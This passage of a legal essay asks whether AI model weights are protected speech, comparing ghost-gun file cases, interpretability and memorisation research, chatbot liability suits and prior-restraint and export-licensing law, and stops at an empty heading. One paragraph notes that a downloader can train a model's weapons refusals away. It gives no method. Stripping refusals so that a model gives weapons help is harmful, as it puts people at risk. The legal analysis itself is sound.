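Under Krause's test, unlike the one in *Junger*, a publisher may lose before the government has to give any reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code, but this is true only in that the Third Circuit had never ruled on the question before.

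Two weeks after the decision, a federal court in Florida adopted the test and refused temporary relief in another case, according to Josh Blackman and Charles Flores's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Blackman and Flores represent Defense Distributed and ask the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

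Blackman and Flores are right that the two appeals courts disagree, and they call the case ideal for settling the matter. The complaint's vagueness is a good reason to doubt that, because the justices would have to decide when code is speech without knowing exactly what was in the files. The justices could also take up only the petition's other question, whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas.

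### Gun files compared with weights

Defense Distributed says in its complaint that its files are "mere information stores" that do not execute themselves, and that printing a gun takes other software and equipment. A weight file fits this description closely, since it needs an inference engine to run. Krause quotes the passage but does not say how much the need for other tools matters. *Corley*, the DVD case, suggests that it matters little if the remaining steps are quick.

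Model weights are usually ready to use once downloaded. Someone who downloads a gun design may have to slice it, choose settings, print the parts for many hours and assemble them, while someone who downloads a model in a standard format can load it into free software and start typing. Because developers post weights in those formats so that people can run them, a version of paragraph (c) written for weights would cover almost every open-weight release. It would also suit weights better than the encryption rule does, since it does not depend on whether anyone has published the source code.

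The equipment needed to use the files partly supports the developers' case. A printer that can make a Liberator costs a few hundred dollars, and the maker has to add only a cartridge and a nail for a firing pin. A small model runs on a laptop, but Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre chips. This weakens the government's argument that posting a file gives everyone a working copy, at least for the largest models. However, people can rent the chips, which reduces the difference, and one running model can serve many people at once, while a printer makes one gun at a time.

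Gun files are much easier to read than model weights. An engineer who opens a CAD file sees the part, can rotate it, and can measure the thickness of the chamber wall. Even G-code is readable, though tedious, because each line gives a position and an amount of plastic. A reader can learn nothing comparable by looking at weights. If a court held that a CAD drawing of a pistol was not speech, a developer would struggle to defend weights as speech on the ground that people can read them. A ruling in favour of the drawing would not help the developer much, because it would probably rest on what engineers learn by looking at the drawing.

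An engineer can change one dimension in a CAD drawing and know what will happen, but nobody can edit a model by hand with that precision, so users change it by training it further. This makes "readiness" a poor test of danger. A developer could post a model that refuses to help with weapons, and somebody else could train the refusals away. The posted model would be ready to run, but it would need more training before it gave the help with weapons that worried the government, much as a CAD file needs one more step before a gun can be printed from it.

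Gun files and model weights differ most in their range of uses. A receiver file makes a receiver, and federal law defines that part, so BIS could write a narrow rule that leaves other files alone. But one set of model weights can translate a contract, write a poem or find a flaw in a hospital's software. A licensing rule for the weights would restrict all of these uses, so the government would find it harder to show that the rule is closely tailored to the dangerous ones.

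A legislature also could not regulate model weights simply by copying New Jersey's wording. Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was unconstitutionally vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause rejected this because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a fact about the file and does not depend on the programmer's skill. But whether a model "may be used" to design a pathogen depends a great deal on what the user already knows and how they phrase their questions. A law on weights would need a more exact measure, such as a score on a specified test.

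## Whether model weights are speech

As of early December 2026, no US court had ruled on whether model weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern source code, DVD software and computer files for making guns, and they differ on what a publisher has to prove. Vagle (2026) calls the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Lawyers and advocacy groups have argued about it since early 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for public comments on open-weight models.

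Two articles in the online journal Lawfare make the main case against treating model weights as protected speech. Rozenshtein wrote the first alone. The second, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, answers free speech objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, and he wrote it with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They argue that weights are set by a training program rather than written by a person, that no person can read them, and that people share them so that a computer can run the model, which makes sharing them conduct. On this view, a law that restricts weights because of what a model can do does not restrict anyone's speech. Mark and Scher also doubt that the First Amendment covers weights, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, call distributing them conduct.

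The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that weights are data and not instructions, that a language model's weights encode a body of speech that people selected, and that all digital speech is unreadable until a program decodes it. He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models must survive strict scrutiny. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also thinks the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

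Paradis's conclusion would not follow even if all his premises were right. A content-neutral law usually gets only intermediate scrutiny, and a rule for every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would apply regardless of the training text's content. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a rule about the resolution of images, but a content-neutral limit on the size of billboards would ordinarily get intermediate scrutiny too.

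### Who writes the weights

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech requires a person who intends it. The black armbands that students wore to school to protest against the Vietnam War were speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. The paper quotes the Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson, who said that models "are grown more than they are programmed". Developers of general-purpose models intend no particular message, because a model that could convey only one would be less useful. They also disown what their models produce. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent the company's views.

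Disclaimers do little to settle whether weights are speech, since newspapers print similar notices beside opinion columns and still have the right to publish the columns. Speech also doesn't require a person to choose every detail. A camera sensor sets millions of numbers when a photographer presses the button, and courts treat the photograph as speech.

Writing in Lawfare, Salib and his co-authors rely on a test for expressive conduct that the Supreme Court used in 1974 in the case of a student who had taped a peace symbol to a flag. The person must mean "to convey a particularized message", and onlookers must be likely to understand it. The Court loosened this test in *Hurley* (1995), which let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group. It reasoned that protection cannot require a narrow, specific message, because that would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. It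 also held that the organisers were speaking when they chose who could march, though they had not made the marchers' banners.

*Hurley* helps developers because they make many choices of that kind. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice cited whether a model has a sense of humour and how hard it pushes back when a user is wrong. Some companies also write long documents describing the values they want a model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems, and this is surely right. But protecting the document does not by itself exempt the model from regulation, just as a building still needs a permit even though its architect's essay about how it should feel is speech.

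The fact that no one wrote each number individually therefore proves little about whether the weights are speech. Whether the developer is saying anything through the file as a whole matters more. Pollock could look at the finished canvas and decide that it was what he wanted to show people. A developer can test a model's answers and learn its general character, but will never see most of what it can produce. A general-purpose model can also argue either side of most questions.

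### Reading a model's weights

Rozenshtein claims that people cannot understand weights except by running the model or analysing it by computer. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have widened that exception. Salib and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that leading experts had needed months to begin to understand one medium-sized model, which was a fair statement at the time.

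Researchers had already understood some very small models almost completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, so that 112 plus 2 makes 1. Nobody told the network how to do it. By studying its weights, they found that it turned each number into an angle and relied on a rule from school trigonometry:

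$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *ω* sets how far round a circle each step goes. The network then output the answer *c* that made $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ largest across several values of *ω*. Nanda and colleagues had found a method in the weights that no person had programmed.

Progress on large models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented "Texas" internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that internal pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they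 tried. They also had to observe a simplified copy of the model as it processed each prompt, rather than read the weights as one would read text.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make weights easier to follow by training small models in which nearly all the weights were zero. They could then trace by hand how a model selects a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text in Python code. Such models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so developers are unlikely to build commercial products this way soon.

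Given this interpretability research, it would be wrong to tell a court that weights are impossible to read, though hardly anyone reads them. Needing a computer to read them is not in itself an objection, since astronomers also need one to interpret telescope data. In *Corley*, evidence that programmers read object code helped persuade the court that it could be speech, and interpretability researchers could give similar evidence about weights. That evidence would help a scientist who wants to share a model with other scientists much more than it would help a company that posts a model for millions of people to chat with.

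Kerr's padlock objection also applies to interpretability research, because Lindsey and colleagues learned about Claude much as someone learns about a lock by taking it apart. Tien's reply to Kerr does not help here, because no convention gives a meaning to the four-millionth number in a weight file, and the developer did not choose that number for anyone to understand. The research therefore shows that weights contain information people can discover, but not that developers communicate it. A researcher who posts a small network so that colleagues can check a published account of how it works has a much better claim to be communicating through the weights, because they all know what the numbers are supposed to show.

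### Instructions, data and decoding

Rozenshtein calls weights instructions to a machine. Paradis objects that computer science distinguishes the steps a computer carries out from the data it works on, and that weights are data. This description is correct, because the inference engine contains the instructions. Courts have usually applied intermediate scrutiny to laws against distributing instructions for things like making drugs or evading taxes. Paradis would accept the same standard for laws restricting AI algorithms, but he wants strict scrutiny for laws restricting weights.

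The distinction between instructions and data is too fragile to determine which test applies, because data can function as instructions. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a compiler that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a language-model-style network. It can turn a program that sorts lists into a table of numbers that a standard engine can use to sort lists. Paradis would have to apply a lenient test to the program and a demanding one to the table, although both sort the same lists.

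His point about decoding is stronger. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in an optical fibre, but music and films keep their First Amendment protection in both forms. Copyright law once took the opposite approach. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a player piano roll was not a copy of the music, largely because people could not read it. Congress gave composers rights over such rolls the next year, and the current statute covers works that people can perceive with the help of a machine.

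The digital rights group CDT (2024) takes this reasoning further in comments to the Commerce Department. It accepts that weights are not code and compares them to a very complex database. But it says weights are arguably more expressive than encryption code, because users can "read" them with inference software and receive a vast range of expression.

However, a piano roll plays a tune that somebody composed, and a photo file shows a picture that somebody took. Courts can ignore the encoding because the audience gets what the speaker made. With a weight file, there is no text to recover until someone writes a prompt. The text then varies with the prompt, and often varies even when a user repeats the same prompt, because the software picks words partly at random. Paradis acknowledges that language models differ from ordinary compression in this way, but sees nothing in existing law that makes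 the difference matter. It probably does matter, because a developer who cannot identify what the file decodes to will struggle to show what speech the government has censored.

### Curation and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Paradis could answer that the developer expresses a message by selecting the training text. Researchers carefully choose which texts to include and how often to train the model on each one, and copyright law protects compilations for choices like these even when nobody owns the items in them.

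His main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a July 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it enforces its own content rules in a feed such as Facebook's. The majority wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others".

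The majority did not consider feeds that respond only to what users click on and apply no content standards set by the platform. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose, ruling on a law about addictive social media features, treated only some parts of a feed as expressive. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling, under which platforms have a right to block posts but not to recommend them. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, defends the ruling, arguing that removing hate speech is expressive but a feature that maximises engagement regardless of what the posts say is not.

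Training involves both sorts of choice. A developer who removes racist pages from the training text is acting like a moderator. Removing duplicate pages, or adding text only because more text lowers the loss, is closer to maximising engagement. A developer who relied on curation would therefore need evidence about its own choices. A general statement that models reflect human judgement would probably not be enough under the Third Circuit's approach to gun files.

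The word "presenting" is a larger obstacle. Facebook's users see the posts Facebook selects, and spectators at a parade see the marchers, but someone who downloads a model does not receive the training texts and usually cannot find out what they were.

Paradis's reasoning would also cover models that few people would call speech. A bank could select a million customers' letters and train a model to predict from them who will default on a loan. The letters are speech and selecting them took judgement, but the model produces a credit score. It would be strange if rules about credit scoring had to survive strict scrutiny because of how the bank chose its training data.

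### Memorised text

Some training text does survive in the weights. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the words that come next. For a continuation of 50 pieces of text, that is

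$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next piece. For *P* to reach even one half, the model has to give each correct piece a probability of about 98.6% on average. That is hard to explain unless the model has stored the passage. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely.

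The weights are too small to contain a copy of all the training text. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion pieces of text, which take up around 60 terabytes at four bytes each. The weight file is 140 gigabytes, more than 400 times smaller, whereas good text compression shrinks a file by perhaps ten times. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that the models they tested could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 32 gigabytes of memorised material, or roughly 0.05% of the training text.

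In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether a model is a copy of its training material under copyright law. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because it did not store them. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models output the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The courts had different evidence about what the models could reproduce, so both may have been right about the facts.

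Where a model has memorised a passage, the weights do contain speech, just as a compressed file of the text would. But this is a weak basis for a right to publish the weights. A memorised novel is already widely on sale, so restricting the weights barely affects anyone's access to it. Developers also try to stop their models from reciting books, which makes it hard to argue that they publish weights to share those books. And a company that told a court its weights contained other people's books would strengthen the case of the authors suing it.

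### Scientific data, tools and the right to receive information

Several intermediate positions avoid having to call the weights of every model speech or deny them any protection.

Rozenshtein considers one of them, which treats weights as scientific data. A reader learns as little from the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer as from a list of weights, yet a ban on publishing that output would alarm most scientists. He replies that people mainly use weights to run a model and rarely as a description of something. That is true of most downloads, but use varies with the person. A published genome can guide a machine that makes DNA, but biologists still publish genomes to describe organisms. A court could protect a laboratory that shares weights for study without protecting every company that distributes the same file.

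Salib and his co-authors prefer to call general-purpose models tools for composing or refining expression, and they accept that such tools have some protection. At the panel, Barthold cited a tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, and the Supreme Court struck down a tax like that in 1983. But that tax singled out the press, and a few large newspapers paid nearly all of it. Salib and his co-authors agree that, under the tools approach, a law forbidding models to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. A law against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons would probably be upheld. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies.

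EFF's June 2026 statement against the export order on Anthropic's models repeats the slogan "Code Is Still Speech", but its argument fits this approach better than it fits the slogan. The argument is about access to tools and does not depend on anybody reading weights. EFF also accepts that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

The last intermediate position is based on the user's right to receive information. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since *Lamont*, and CDT argues that it applies even if neither the developer nor the model counts as a speaker. Rozenshtein concedes part of this. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the object code on the disc is not speech, because the ban would stop people from playing it. But he adds that most people use models through the cloud, so they do not need the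 weights.

That answer works only while the hosted models remain available. If the government also restricted access to them, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, a downloaded copy might be the only way to use a comparable model. Some people also need the weights for reasons connected with speech. A journalist may not want to send confidential documents to a company's servers, and a novelist may find that every hosted model refuses to write a violent scene. These users would have a better case against a ban on all open weights than against a ban on only the most dangerous models.

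### Model outputs since *Garcia*

The argument from users assumes that what they receive from a model is speech, and courts have not settled that either. In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* had caused his death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit and, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), cited Justice Scalia's remark that the amendment refers to speech and not to speakers.

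Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. Drawing on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, she wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She found it insufficient to compare chatbots to video games or social media without explaining how they were alike. But in the heading of that part of her order, she said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", as *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

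These two rulings are consistent only because she left the first question open. Atkinson and colleagues argue that users cannot have a right to receive speech if there is no speech to receive. At the panel, Barthold replied to arguments of that kind by pointing out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights. The example shows that people can have a right to receive speech from a speaker who has no rights himself. But Aristotle was a person who meant what he wrote, so the example leaves open whether there must be a speaker at all.

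Free speech advocates criticised the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says it was wrong, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. No appeals court reviewed it, because the parties settled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance. OpenAI has raised a similar defence in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

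The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a March ruling on a California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. The court treated the disclosures as commercial speech and found that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. It had no reason to consider the model weights.

Scholars disagree about whether model outputs are protected speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that they are speech and not conduct, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases protection on the right to information and on editorial control. Alexander Tsesis, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), thinks it matters that language models lack intentions and reason. Salib and his co-authors give a more practical version of that argument. ChatGPT can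 describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm. OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about the subject, so the description is hard to attribute to them, and the user who asked did not know it either.

A ruling that outputs are speech would not settle whether weights are, just as a printing press is a machine even though the newspapers it prints are speech. Trevino and Nikolich accept that users may have rights in a model's answers but deny that the weights are speech. A ruling that outputs are not speech would hurt developers more, because the argument based on users' rights would fail and CDT's claim that weights are expressive would lose most of its support.

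### Nine hand-set weights

The premises against protection describe large trained models, and they fail for some small ones. Suppose a teacher wants to show how a network can tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each switch, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the function *s* gives 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. The teacher writes

$$h_1 = s(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = s(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$
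$$y = s(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5)$$

The first line detects whether at least one switch is on, and the second detects whether both are. The third gives 1 when the first is true and the second is not. The network has nine weights, counting the constants: 1, 1, −0.5, 1, 1, −1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. These weights are speech as clearly as Bernstein's code was, because a person chose every one of them, a student can read them, and the teacher wrote them down to explain something.

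A training program could produce the same nine numbers. The file would be identical but have no author, and a teacher who printed it in a textbook would communicate just as much as if a person had chosen the numbers. So how the weights were produced cannot alone determine whether they are speech. It matters more whether they are shared to communicate something and whether people can read them, and both usually become less likely as networks grow.

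### Weights in a book

Export law treats a printed book differently from a file, as Karn found with his floppy disk. Someone could try to use this difference by printing a model's weights. If each weight takes four characters and a page holds a thousand weights, a model with 70 billion weights fills 70 million pages, or 140,000 volumes of 500 pages each. Buyers abroad could scan the volumes, as volunteers in Europe did in 1997 with the printed source code of the encryption program PGP, which was far shorter.

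Books of printed model weights would probably be outside the EAR. But the First Amendment should give them no more protection than the weight file, because a reader learns no more from the numbers on paper than on a screen.

Rozenshtein accepts that distributing weights can still be expressive if someone does it to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation. A protester who hands out a single page of weights in front of the Commerce Department is plainly making a point. A court would then apply the test from *O'Brien*, and the protester would almost certainly win, since nobody can run a model from one page of its weights. Someone who posted the whole model with the same message would probably lose if the government had good evidence that the model was dangerous.

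### A model that argues for one political view

Suppose a campaign group trains an open model further to argue for abolishing income tax, then posts the new weights so that supporters can use them to write letters and prepare for debates. Paradis's argument is strongest in a case like this. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. His real example is a chatbot that the Chinese Communist Party released to represent "Xi Jinping Thought".

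Even some opponents of protecting weights as speech would hesitate to deny protection to the campaign group's model. Atkinson and colleagues say that protection becomes more likely as a developer directs a model towards a particular output, but that a trivial filter should not be enough. The campaign group has a message, chose its training examples to convey it, and expects users to recognise it. A law against models that oppose income tax would be unconstitutional whether or not weights are speech, because its purpose would be to suppress that view. The government can also violate the First Amendment by punishing a company for its opinions. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports a ruling that the government did so when it blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and that ruling did not depend on whether the company's weights are speech.

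A neutral safety rule is different. If the original model can find flaws in hospital software, the new one probably can too, and its opinions about tax do not make it safer. *Corley*'s comparison with keys that have slogans on them works better here than it did for DVD software, because a developer often can separate the slogan from the key. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves a table of original weights *W* alone and trains two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

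$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a typical setting, *A* and *B* together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The group could post only *A* and *B*, and anyone who already had the original model could add them to it. A government worried about hacking could restrict the original model but not the small file, which would make its rule much easier to defend.

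### A protein model

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that biologists write as a string of letters. A model can learn to continue such strings as a language model continues sentences. Thomas Hayes and colleagues used a model called ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025). They removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the version they released openly.

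Paradis leaves models like ESM3 out of his argument. Protein sequences are not speech, so the weights cannot inherit protection from them, and Salib and his co-authors give protein design as an example of a non-expressive use. ESM3 also shows a limit of the curation argument. Its developers selected the training data carefully, but they did so to make the model less dangerous, and leaving out viruses expresses no opinion about them.

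A protein model may have a better claim than a chatbot to protection as speech, because it can be shared as scientific data. Elana Simon and James Zou, in *InterPLM* (2025), found patterns inside a protein model that match things biologists already recognise, such as the sites where other molecules attach. Scientists who share such a model are partly sharing a description of nature, and their colleagues study it for that reason. That should help a laboratory resist a vague or sweeping ban. It would help much less against a narrow rule for models that can design toxins, because the government would be concerned with what people could make.

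## When the government may stop publication in advance

Even if a court decided that model weights are speech, the government might be able to stop a developer from posting them. Officials have occasionally kept people from publishing plain text, either by asking a court for an order against a particular publication, such as a magazine article, or by running a licensing system in which everyone who works on a subject needs permission to publish. Courts presume that both are unconstitutional. Arguments over an order are mostly about how dangerous the text is, while arguments over a licensing system are also about how much discretion officials have, how long they can take and who can overrule them.

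### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* began publishing parts of a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. No statute authorised such an order, so the administration relied on the President's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces.

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. In a three-paragraph unsigned opinion, the Court held that the government had a "heavy burden" to justify a prior restraint and had not met it. The Court did not explain what would meet that burden, so lawyers look to the separate opinions that all nine justices wrote.

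Justices Black and Douglas thought the government could never stop a newspaper from printing news. Justice Brennan would have allowed an order only on proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers often quote Stewart's words as the Court's test, although only two justices signed them.

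The test is very demanding. Justice Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, and Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but both voted for the newspapers. White relied partly on the lack of a statute authorizing the government to block publication, and added that it might still prosecute the newspapers after publication.

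An order against posting model weights would easily meet Stewart's requirement that the harm be irreparable, because nobody can recall the copies. The government would have more trouble showing that the harm would "surely" result and be "immediate." The harm would depend on what some unknown person later did with the model, and the government could rarely prove that in advance.

### The hydrogen bomb article

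Eight years later, the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public information. This time the government had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, as well as some data on nuclear materials, unless officials have declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so a private citizen's own idea can be restricted data from the moment they think of it. People call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe it will be used against the United States or to help a foreign country, and it allows injunctions.

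In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that some of the material was public, but found ideas in the article that he could not find elsewhere. He also thought that a skilled person could create dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

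Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers were historical, the government had not convincingly explained how they affected national security, and Congress had passed no law covering them. He concluded that the hydrogen bomb article met Stewart's test.

That conclusion is doubtful on Warren's own findings. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", and that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country work faster. Neither finding comes close to showing that harm would "surely" follow or that it would be "immediate". Warren actually relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", in effect multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. He reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear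 war.

A government that feared a catastrophe from open weights would find this reasoning attractive, and it could add that weights are closer to a working tool than Morland's article was. But under this reasoning, a large enough loss justifies suppression at almost any probability, and officials can imagine very large losses from many technologies.

The decision is also weak authority because the appeal ended without a ruling on the First Amendment. A Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information that September, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

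### Two views of licensing in 1978

These cases concerned single publications, but the State Department was licensing whole fields of technical data under the ITAR. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned a professional society for engineers that its conferences on cryptography might break those rules. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, considered the problem in a May 1978 memo to President Carter's science adviser.

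The office concluded that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists and mathematicians to get a licence before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It found that the standards for refusing a licence were too vague and that the rules did not provide for prompt review by a court. It thought review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedures. The opinion was legal advice and did not invalidate the rules, which the State Department was still applying to Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s.

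In July 1978 the Ninth Circuit took a more favourable view of the same licensing system in *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, a California company, lacked the required licence when it gave French aerospace firms know-how for making parts that could go into missiles. The court read the rules narrowly, to cover only data significantly and directly related to a particular item on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to show that the sender knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient wanted it for weapons. The court reasoned that the rules, read this way, controlled help to foreign arms makers and were not an unlawful prior restraint, and it ordered a new trial.

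The two conclusions can be reconciled because Edler was helping identified customers, while the cryptographers wanted to publish for anyone who was interested. A developer who sends weights to a foreign missile manufacturer is in Edler's position, but one who posts them has no particular recipient in mind, although it can guess that some downloaders will have bad intentions. If that guess counted as "reason to know", *Edler*'s limit would mean very little, because anyone who writes a chemistry textbook could make the same guess.

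### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

The procedures that the Office of Legal Counsel wanted come from a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system could delay a film for months before a judge saw it. A state could require cinemas to submit films in advance only under these conditions:

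- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The cinema does not have to prove that it is harmless.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- Until the court rules, the censor may do no more than preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

In later cases about march permits, the Court added that a licensing law must give officials narrow and definite standards. In a 2002 case about large events in Chicago's parks, it relaxed the procedural rules for content-neutral permits. The city did not have to go to court whenever it refused a permit, but it still needed standards clear enough for a judge to apply.

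Brennan wrote the opinion in *Freedman*, and in a footnote to his Pentagon Papers opinion he explained why it did not help the government. Film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so their procedure sorted unprotected films from protected ones. Nobody doubted that the First Amendment protected the Pentagon Papers, but the government wanted to suppress them because of the danger of publication. No procedure could make up for a lack of proof that the danger was great enough.

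This footnote is a single justice's view, but it matters for weights. If weights are protected speech, an agency that licenses their release must follow *Freedman*'s rules, and it could follow every one and still lose because its evidence of danger was too weak.

### Export licences compared

Export licensing lacks most of these safeguards.

| What a licence to publish needs | What an applicant for an export licence gets |
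|---|---|
| Narrow and definite standards | Published review policies for many listed items, but officials have wide room to judge national security and foreign policy |
| A short, fixed deadline | A decision or a referral to the President within 90 days, with pauses that don't count, and no deadline for the President |
| A censor who must go to court | An appeal within the Commerce Department, after which the applicant has to sue |
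| A prompt ruling, with the burden on the government | Very limited court review and no timetable |

The last row reflects the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually lets people who disagree with a federal agency ask a court to decide whether it acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence, but Congress exempted export control decisions from that kind of review. When a Chinese textile company sued to get off the Entity List, the federal appeals court in Washington considered only whether the Commerce Department had clearly exceeded its legal powers, and held in 2022 that it probably had not.

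A developer could still bring a First Amendment claim, because courts do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress makes that very clear. But the developer would have to start the lawsuit, a burden *Freedman* places on the government, and keep the weights to itself in the meantime.

The safeguards apply only to licences closely connected with expression, so they do not make the licensing of lathes unlawful. Because of the exclusion for published technology, most publication needs no export licence. If BIS removed model weights from that exclusion, it would use a system designed for shipments to decide who may publish. The developer's best argument would then be about the system's procedures, as Bernstein's was.

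### A hypothetical licence for dangerous weights

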